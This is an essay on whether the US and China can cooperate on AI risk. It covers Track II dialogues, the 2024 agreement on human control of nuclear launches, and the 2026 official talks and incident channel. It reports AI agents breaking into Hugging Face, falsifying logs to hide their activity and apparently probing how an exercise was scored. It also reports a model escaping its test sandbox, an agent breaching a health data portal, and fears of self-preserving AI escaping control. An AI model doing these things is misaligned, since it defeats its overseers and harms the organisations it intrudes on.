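Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. On this subject, the White House summary of the meeting mentioned only human control over that decision. This wording would allow a country to use AI to analyse radar warnings, as long as a person decided whether to fire. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader agreement, in which the leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement in similar terms.

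The agreement did not require either leader to believe in AGI. A machine that launches missiles by mistake is frightening because people already know what the missiles would do. The AI could be quite ordinary software, and American and Chinese specialists had been discussing the resulting catastrophe since 1988. The two governments could therefore agree on a danger from AI six months after failing to agree in Geneva on whether runaway AI was worth discussing.

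The agreement also required little of either country. In 2022, the United States had adopted a policy of keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, and China gave no sign of wanting to hand the decision to a computer. The leaders announced no inspections, and the principle did not affect anyone's access to chips. These low demands could explain their success as well as the older picture does, and a single case cannot separate the two explanations. But each country gained something from the other's promise, since neither could ensure on its own that a human stayed in charge of the other's missiles.

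Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He found them uninterested, and the two governments did not move to revive it until 2026.

### Eleven rounds and a glossary

In an unofficial (Track II) dialogue, American and Chinese specialists had already agreed on human control of nuclear launches. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy started the dialogue in October 2019 and had held 11 rounds by January 2025. That month, several participants described their work in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Most of the speakers were specialists in security or governance, so this was only loosely a scientist dialogue.

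Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, said he was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima, but he did not claim that the dialogue had led them to do so. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose foundation funds the dialogue, gave no evidence when he traced the progress on nuclear weapons to the glossary of AI terms that the two teams had published three months before Lima. Some participants may have passed the idea to their governments, but the glossary is unlikely to be the reason the two presidents endorsed it.

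The founders feared an arms race in which each country misread the other's actions and stumbled into a war neither wanted. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua center, remembers that both sides felt AI could become a huge threat to peace. This worry was shared, but it was not about any particular disaster. The participants soon found that they defined even basic terms differently.

In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on its understanding of various topics. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. Some people who wanted to introduce military AI quickly argued that the other country did not understand the dangers and would take no precautions. The memos helped counter that argument by showing each team that the other knew what might go wrong. They gave the participants the mutual knowledge that American and Soviet scientists had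 lacked in the early 1950s.

The glossary took more work. Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua center who joined the terminology group in 2023, said its members wanted both to agree on definitions of phrases such as "meaningful human control" and to learn why the two sides understood them differently. The group took encouragement from the joint nuclear glossary that the five main nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

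The word "control" shows why this was necessary. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, notes in the DigiChina forum that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. If an American and a Chinese official both promise to keep AI under human control, one may be thinking of a machine that resists its makers and the other of a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

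The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, and she left it unclear which country was responsible. She had wondered whether the participants were ready to talk about using nuclear weapons, but she included the subject from the first attempt and found that they were.

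They disagreed about AGI. The moderator, Ryan Hass of Brookings, had noticed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when or whether it would arrive. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, did not think current methods would lead to it. Dong suggested the gap arose because Chinese start-ups have to make money quickly and so concentrate on practical uses. Schneider thought whether a system really counted as AGI was somewhat academic. She was more worried that leaders would believe a system was good enough to trust with decisions about war.

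By January 2025 this dialogue had lasted more than five years without a shared image of runaway AI, which counts against the claim that talks about AI need one. But the participants could all imagine a war between their countries, including a nuclear one, so they did have some image of catastrophe.

### Comparing documents from both countries

Two groups of researchers have looked for shared fears in American and Chinese writing. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024 and read them line by line in the original languages. They labelled each relevant passage with the risk or policy it discussed, then rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. This was sensible, since a government may sign a declaration mostly to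 be polite.

They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. The areas of strong overlap included transparency and reliability, which concern ordinary product faults rather than human extinction. Two governments can also both want reliable AI but have different uses in mind, such as hospitals for one and missiles for the other.

The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. Two of the researchers rated each case separately and settled differences by discussion, but the team did not calculate how consistently its members had labelled passages. The team used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. One of the main American sources was Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The following month his vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about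 safety".

Wasil and Durgin looked for more extreme fears and found close matches. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a Chinese computer scientist best known for helping to build the country's internet censorship, wrote that AI systems might come to harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In 2023 Bengio described the same kind of accident to a US Senate committee, saying that an AI whose goals included preserving itself could escape human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe, an idea also familiar in the United States.

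These quotations show that some people in both countries hold these fears, but not how many. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they did not cover the debate over how likely those risks were. They acknowledge that their method was subjective and not meant to be systematic, and they describe the Chinese scholars concerned about existential risk as an "influential minority". They also found official Chinese worries with no American counterpart, such as AI-generated text that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

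### Disagreement at home

Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, said in July 2024 that AI posed a greater existential risk to humans than nuclear or biological weapons. According to Mint, others who share his concern include Zhang and Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, believes that AGI systems will eventually see humans as humans see ants. His comparison describes how such systems would regard humans without specifying what disaster would follow.

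Other influential Chinese figures put development first. Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who directs a state-backed AGI programme, compared AI's importance to that of the Mao-era project to build nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and a satellite. He was explaining why China must have AI, whereas another Chinese scientist had used the bomb to explain why AI is frightening. In 2024 the science minister, Yin Hejun, revived a party slogan to argue that development was China's greatest source of security. A year later, at the World AI Conference, he listed technological monopolies and unequal access among the main challenges of AI.

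In this dispute, the industry ministry drew attention to safety, while the science ministry, the economic planners and most of the security establishment were more afraid of falling behind America. As a result, a national AI law planned for 2024 dropped off the government's agenda. Xi's position was unclear. In June 2024 he wrote to Yao to praise his work, and in July a meeting of the party's Central Committee for the first time called for monitoring of AI safety. The meeting's report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters. It came two months after the Geneva talks, so the delegation's dismissive tone there did not represent all of Chinese policy.

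Americans were no more united. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) notes that sceptics like him were missing from the Beijing dialogue. In Congress, Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserved attention, while four senators noted in 2024 that people did not yet agree on what AGI meant. Mint reports that Western opponents of regulation often point to Chinese developers who face no such restraint. Yao and his allies complicate that argument because they want restraint in China too.

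### Scientists who agreed and governments that did not

The scientists feared AI before their dialogue began. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a small group of Chinese scientists had been worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. In May 2023, five months before Ditchley, Zhang and Zeng joined Hinton, Bengio and many others in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Each side therefore knew that some people on the other were afraid. This fits the claim that a shared fear comes before dialogue. The meetings probably did not create the fear, though they may have spread it. But the statement did not explain how extinction would happen, so if a shared image has to be a concrete picture, these scientists began talking without one.

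The participants also had other reasons to talk. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017. Yao spent decades at American universities before he moved to Tsinghua. Like the physicists at Pugwash, many of the participants knew one another's work. The organisers could also choose people who were already worried, so agreement among them is a poor guide to what their colleagues think.

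Their governments shared much less. On the second day of the Beijing dialogue in March 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Two months later, the Chinese delegation in Geneva showed none. The organisers had an interest in reporting a warm welcome, and the officials in Beijing may have been only polite, or may not have been the ones sent to Geneva. The Chinese government still let its scientists sign statements about existential risk that its negotiators would not take up. The Soviet government had done something similar when it let Alexander Topchiev attend the London meeting of 1955. The Chinese leadership never condemned the scientists' view as Khrushchev had condemned Malenkov's, and it kept listening to people who held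 it. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in public three months later that self-improving AI could exceed human control. It isn't known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

In 2026 Tsinghua's CISS, which runs the dialogue with Brookings, wrote that experts had already discussed many of the technical questions in the International Dialogues and other Track II meetings. It said the main obstacle to official progress was more political than technical, and asked the two governments not to add sanctions or technology restrictions before they met. This request resembled the Chinese delegation's earlier complaint in Geneva about export controls, but the people making it took the risks of AI seriously.

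## The AI incidents of 2026 and the official dialogue that followed

In May 2026, two years after the failed talks in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss AI again. An American company had recently kept a model from the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. In July, AI agents broke into the systems of a real company. If events can give rival governments a shared image of an AI catastrophe, these incidents are the best candidates so far.

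### Mythos and the May summit

Anthropic, an American AI company, gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release in the spring of 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare programmes. They feared what someone might do with it, so their alarm was more like the alarm over nuclear winter, a predicted catastrophe, than the alarm over Hiroshima, though testers could at least try the model.

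Officials told the newspaper that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI before Trump's visit to Beijing. A senior American official said the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" and had not decided what form the channel would take. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, said the Trump team had lacked interest in such talks, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

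The evidence of alarm is fairly good for Washington but thin for Beijing, because the officials and former officials the newspaper quotes are American. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", but he meant their fear of never catching up. An American official who worries about hospitals is also alarmed by Mythos, but is picturing a different disaster.

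A week before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, described a scenario that might frighten both governments. It came from two other scholars, who had argued that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world much as the COVID pandemic did. MacCarthy and Schonander thought experts in the two countries already had "a very general understanding" of the dangers. They wanted official talks to lay the groundwork for a fuller one, and expected most of that shared understanding to come from dialogue.

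The official statements after the summit contained no such picture. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue about AI between their governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he speaks of developing AI and governing it better for the sake of human civilisation, but he names no danger. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, reported that the White House had not yet confirmed the dialogue, although Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi discussed AI.

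### The intrusions

In July, AI agents using OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking part in a safety exercise. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and that they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the exercise was scored.

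Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, in a case concerning Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Because the disclosure came late, the breach could not add to whatever alarm the Hugging Face intrusion caused at the time, and governments that had not heard about it could not share an image of it.

A Chinese model also got past its restrictions in August. Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This happened in a test and was much less serious than a break-in at a company, but it made it harder for Beijing to treat misbehaving agents as a purely American problem.

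### From New York to Shenzhen

The first official AI talks of Trump's presidency took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* had reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Bessent told reporters that the meeting had dealt successfully with trade and AI.

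When the Washington summit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange, on AI's risks and benefits, was due by November. Trump sounded less worried than Xi. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control.

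In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. But the incident channel was still not working in mid-November. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* cites several people familiar with the discussions as saying that communication had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

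Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Bessent and He were due to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel on the sidelines. What the public learned afterwards came in three pieces:

- Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the official news agency.
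- Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them.
- Bessent told the television network CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

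Bessent's claim is the most specific and the hardest to verify. The agreement he describes would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. The Chinese account supports the general idea of human control but not a military commitment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cover his interview, but neither reports any result from his own talks on testing or the incident channel.

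Six months of diplomacy had produced a dialogue, a channel not yet operating in mid-November, and a shared phrase about human control. The phrase is weaker than it looks, since "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control.

### Alarm, trade and the summit calendar

Trump and Xi had several reasons to restart AI talks in 2026. They were trying to preserve a trade truce and expected to meet four times in one year, and an AI dialogue gave them something to announce. The order of events helps to distinguish these motives from alarm about the AI incidents.

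| 2026 | Incidents and warnings | Official steps |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Limited release of Mythos | Quiet discussions, then an agreement in Beijing to hold a dialogue |
| July | Intrusion at Hugging Face | None announced |
| August | Kimi K3 gets past restrictions in a British test | None announced |
| September | Chinese security minister warns about American models | Talks in New York, then agreement in Washington on an incident channel |
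| November | Chinese party journal warns of an "intelligence explosion" | Meeting in Shenzhen |

The best argument that alarm led to the AI talks is a comparison with an earlier summit. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed a trade truce, but they did not restart the AI talks. The leaders and much of the trade agenda were the same in May 2026, so neither can easily explain why AI talks followed only the second meeting, whereas Mythos was new.

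American domestic policy also changed. By early May the Trump administration was considering requiring government review of new AI models before release, and in June it issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. The administration would not have needed to consider new burdens on American companies if it had only wanted a friendly announcement for a summit.

Alarm explains much less of the pace. The Hugging Face incident was an actual break-in, yet the two governments held no official AI talks for about ten weeks afterwards. On 3 September, Xiao (2026) still found it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The talks came just before Xi's visit, and the next exchange was due when Trump would be in China for APEC. Officials seem to have scheduled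 their meetings around the presidents' travel.

American officials were already proposing an emergency channel in May, before the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The intrusion may have made the channel's purpose easier to explain. A frightening new capability apparently did more to start the talks than the intrusion did to speed them up.

Some evidence also points to trade bargaining as a reason for the dialogue. Bessent and He were handling both trade and AI, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade matters. The White House announced the incident channel alongside Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*,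 Beijing had treated the earlier AI dialogue largely as a way to stabilise relations, much like past climate talks.

The events of November, though, suggest that neither government was trading AI safety for something else. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid this kind of step just before a dialogue. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still spoke in favour of cooperation on AI risks. American officials insist that chip restrictions are not negotiable, and there is no sign that China won a concession on them by agreeing to discuss safety.

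Alarm over Mythos probably put AI on the agenda, at least for Washington, and the summit calendar then determined when officials met. The desire for stable relations helps explain why Beijing agreed to talk. This judgement covers only a few months of diplomacy and is based mostly on what officials chose to tell reporters, so records released later could well show it to be wrong.

Trump's change of tone in November is harder to explain. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Two months later he promised joint guardrails and said of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, that "it may be too super". In between, his party had done badly in the midterm elections, and growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. KJZZ does not connect the outages to AI. He may have become more worried, or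 he may have wanted to appear to be dealing with a problem that worried voters.

### How each side read the incidents

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in an article of 13 September that the most capable American models could seriously endanger the computer networks on which essential services in China depend. He named Mythos and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples. Americans had worried that somebody might use Mythos against American banks and hospitals. Chen was concerned about similar harm to China from a rival country's technology.

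Bessent made a matching argument about China, telling CNBC after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. So each government could take the intrusions as a reason to strengthen itself, just as General Groves could with Hersey's account of Hiroshima.

Chinese officials and commentators also questioned American oversight of AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Beijing's position is that the United States endangers the global order by letting private firms pursue general AI almost unchecked. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side had raised doubts about whether American rules for the most advanced models were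 sufficient. He added that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

But when the heads of American companies called in September for a slower pace, an editorial in the state-run *China Daily* described their proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese official could believe both that American companies are reckless and that their warnings are self-serving, and would then be hard to reassure.

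Even the Hugging Face incident is described differently in China. Xiao writes that a Chinese open-source model helped to contain the OpenAI agent, and she takes this as evidence for international cooperation. Hugging Face said it used the Chinese model to analyse the intrusion, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. This was a smaller role than containing an attack, but Xiao's larger point holds, because an American company needed a Chinese model to understand what American agents had done.

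Liu Chong proposed a way to deal with these differences soon after the September summit. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. His argument appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, and 최 summarised it for Korean readers in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu thinks the two countries should build a common understanding of new AI risks before they try to build trust. He believes AI changes too quickly for clear red lines, so governments should adjust their response as the danger grows.

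He wants governments, companies and researchers to share terms precise enough to answer three questions:

- How much can an AI system do on its own before its autonomy counts as dangerous?
- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
- At what point should a developer slow down or stop training?

The two countries would not need the same industrial policy, and neither would have to hand over its core technology. Liu argues that this minimum of cooperation should survive even if their rivalry gets worse. He also says American companies should lead in disclosing information about risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders.

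Liu's questions are good evidence that the incidents had not created a common picture. If the two governments had agreed on what the Hugging Face incident meant, they would already have had at least a rough answer to the second question. They had not even settled on a name for their talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders accepted the term "super intelligence", while The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026) quotes a Chinese statement that calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

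His demand for disclosure is reasonable, but it also serves Chinese interests. The minister who oversees his institute's parent ministry had just described American models as a threat to China, and details of how those models fail could help Chinese security agencies as well as safety researchers. Chinese companies would have less to give up, since many already let anyone download their models. But downloading a model does not show outsiders what went wrong while the company was building or testing it. If disclosure is meant to cover incidents, Chinese developers also have things to report.

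Agreement on the general danger was growing at the same time. In September 2024, China's cyberspace regulator had already described AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an AI undergoing an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. The regulator's warning came before the 2026 incidents, so they cannot have given Chinese officials their picture of runaway AI, though they may have made it feel closer.

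### What the incidents lack beside Hiroshima

No deaths have been reported from either intrusion, and deaths make a large difference to how people remember an event. Hersey could follow six survivors through a ruined city, but a journalist writing about Hugging Face would be describing engineers looking at screens. The closest thing to a picture of the attack is its log files, some of which the agents falsified. If a patient suffered because of the Australian breach, the public might yet learn who that person is, but a loss of privacy is hard to photograph.

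Politicians and commentators have borrowed their images of AI catastrophe from other disasters. Britain's foreign secretary spoke of Hiroshima, and MacCarthy and Schonander of COVID. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, also preferred disease. A pathogen suggests a common enemy that crosses borders by accident, whereas a missile suggests a deliberate attack by a rival. Until the two governments agree which of these an escaped AI agent resembles, the same incident can lead them to cooperate or to retaliate.

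They also disagree about what the intrusions foreshadow. After Hiroshima, people argued about strategy, and Mao and Khrushchev drew opposite conclusions from the prospect of nuclear war, but nobody who knew any physics doubted that a second bomb of the same kind would destroy a second city. What happened at Hugging Face doesn't support a comparable prediction of catastrophe. If METR is right about why the agents attacked, two people can accept every fact in the report and still disagree about whether it describes an early case of AI systems acting against human intentions or a badly designed test with weak security.

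Trump seemed to lean towards the second view even after Shenzhen had begun. At the APEC summit he called superintelligence "almost completely good" and rejected any global regulation that might stifle it, though he added that "we have to watch it". Brian Tse, who runs the safety organisation Concordia AI, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. If he is right, the lack of a common picture is more serious among officials than among specialists.

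Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects deadly mistakes by military AI to recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He comes close to saying governments need a disaster. But he also complains that nobody has produced concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wants this done before people pay "a terrible price".

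### Enough for an incident channel

An incident channel may not need a shared image of catastrophe like Hiroshima. People in both countries understand break-ins and can identify the victim and what the intruder reached. Even those who don't believe in superintelligence can still want a phone call when an AI agent from the other country gets into a hospital's computers. Triolo told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, focused on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shut down a hospital.

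This is a strong argument, and the September agreement supports it. A limited, familiar harm was enough to get the two governments to agree on a channel while they still disagreed about runaway AI. In 2024 they had likewise agreed on human control of nuclear launches despite that disagreement.

Triolo pointed out that before the agreement can become a working channel, each government would have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on what it does not know. The late disclosure in Australia shows why that matters. The two sides would then need a common threshold and technical staff to apply it, so they would have to answer Liu's question about what counts as an incident. They can do that without a shared image of catastrophe, but they would still have to do the tedious work of agreeing on terms, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did for their glossary.

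Cyber intrusions are also harder to interpret than a burning city, because governments break into each other's computers on purpose. A Chinese official who finds an American AI agent in a power company's network has to decide whether it escaped or somebody sent it. Xiao worries that a technical failure could look like an attack and provoke retaliation. A warning from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it. Each warning would also reveal something about what the sender's systems can do or what the sender can detect, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

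Officials had begun to talk by the autumn of 2026, but the intrusions had not removed the political obstacles to meetings between researchers. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers were finding it harder to meet. Some had reason to fear that joining a technical discussion would cause problems with later travel or expose their institutions to political trouble. She suggests that they could talk safely online or in third countries.

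## Scenarios, demonstrations and joint assessments in place of a disaster

Several groups have proposed substitutes for an AI Hiroshima, including written scenarios, laboratory demonstrations, expert assessments and joint tests. If one of these worked, American and Chinese scientists would share a picture of the danger without anyone having to die first. But most people who produce them are addressing their own government or public, and something that alarms Washington may look like propaganda in Beijing.

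### Waiting for a Chernobyl

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, often repeats a remark by the head of a leading AI company, whom he doesn't name. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports that the executive expected no effective government action until a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". He thought this was the best case, because otherwise a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe would come later. Russell told NDTV much the same story. The story is second-hand and concerns regulation, not whether scientists can talk to each other. The belief is also convenient for an executive, since it excuses his company from stopping first.

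The reasoning behind it is respectable, though. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments struggle to justify acting against abstract, improbable dangers, but after an incident they only have to respond to a failure everyone has seen.

Nuclear accidents do not always lead to agreement between states. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the United States tightened its own rules and other countries sent observers, but no treaty followed. Chernobyl led to two international conventions within five months, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them after it. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, in the same top category of severity as Chernobyl, led only to a non-binding action plan. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed borders while Moscow kept quiet. This showed that no state had a duty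 to warn its neighbours, a gap that a treaty could fill. The accident at Three Mile Island revealed failings that Americans could correct by themselves.

### What a warning shot would need

A warning shot is a limited AI incident that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act. To get people's attention, it has to be plausible, visceral, early enough for a response to help, and sudden enough that people don't gradually get used to it. For it to lead to restraint, people must also be surprised, blame AI and want less of it, and somebody must have a workable proposal ready.

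Suppose that attackers use AI agents to shut down a country's fuel or power supply for several days. Criminals came close to this without AI agents in 2021, when they broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company stopped its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was technically more impressive, but it drew little attention outside the security world.

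| Condition | AI-assisted attack on fuel or power |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, since hackers have done similar things without AI agents |
| Timely | Probably, since agents can already carry out much of an intrusion |
| Visceral | Yes, if daily life stops for long enough |
| Sudden | Uncertain, because a slow rise in attacks would let people get used to them |
| Unexpected | Doubtful, because experts have predicted such attacks for years |
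| Blamed on AI | Uncertain, because a hostile government might get the blame |
| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful, because defenders would ask for better AI |
| Response ready | Partly, since an incident channel would help but would not limit development |

The attack largely meets the conditions for attention but not those for restraint. A pandemic started with the help of AI would be far more visceral, but scientists still dispute the origin of COVID, and establishing that an AI system had helped design a virus would be even harder than tracing the virus's origin.

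These conditions all concern a single audience, but between rival states, both audiences would also have to draw a similar lesson. If investigators traced the AI agents involved in a blackout to a Chinese model, many Americans would conclude that China was dangerous, and Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans had invented the evidence. People in both countries could remember the blackout for life without sharing an image of what had gone wrong.

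### Warnings that do not come, or that mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI, think the most dangerous systems would give no warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the real problem was bad users and that the companies must hurry to build AI for defence.

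They offer two precedents. After COVID, governments still mostly allowed research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock mostly helps people who already have a plan, even if the plan has little to do with the shock.

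The argument that there will be no warning assumes that AI systems will go quickly from weak to overwhelming. If they instead spend years being dangerous but beatable, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face were, there will be incidents. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim concerns later systems. But they also wrote in August 2025 that people had met the existing warning signs with "a collective shrug", and that describes 2026 less well. Arms Control Association reports that on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to control its pace. No AI disaster had killed large numbers of people by then, so the appeal shows that concern can grow without one. But it came within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, so incidents may still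 be necessary.

Small incidents can also reassure people. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another forum post, predicts that early attempts by AI systems to do harm will look amateurish. It compares them to the near misses of the Cold War, which some people cite as proof that nuclear war was never likely. This reasoning is poor, because the history would look the same whether people had been safe or only lucky. It is also common, and an official who wants to keep developing AI will find it attractive.

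### *AI 2027* and its Chinese readers

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes month by month how an American company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and Beijing gathers its own researchers around a company called DeepCent. Each country sees signs that its AI is untrustworthy but cuts corners on safety anyway because it fears the other. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and negotiates a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

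This is far more concrete than anything the scientists at the International Dialogues have signed. Vice-President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. He also worried about what would happen if the United States paused and China did not, so he still feared losing the race after reading a story in which racing can kill everyone.

Chinese coverage began within a day of publication. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine examples, mostly from the first few days. An article on two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline with every mention of China removed. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views, and its users talked freely about the rivalry. Many objected to China's role as the villain, and some dismissed the report as "semi-science fiction".

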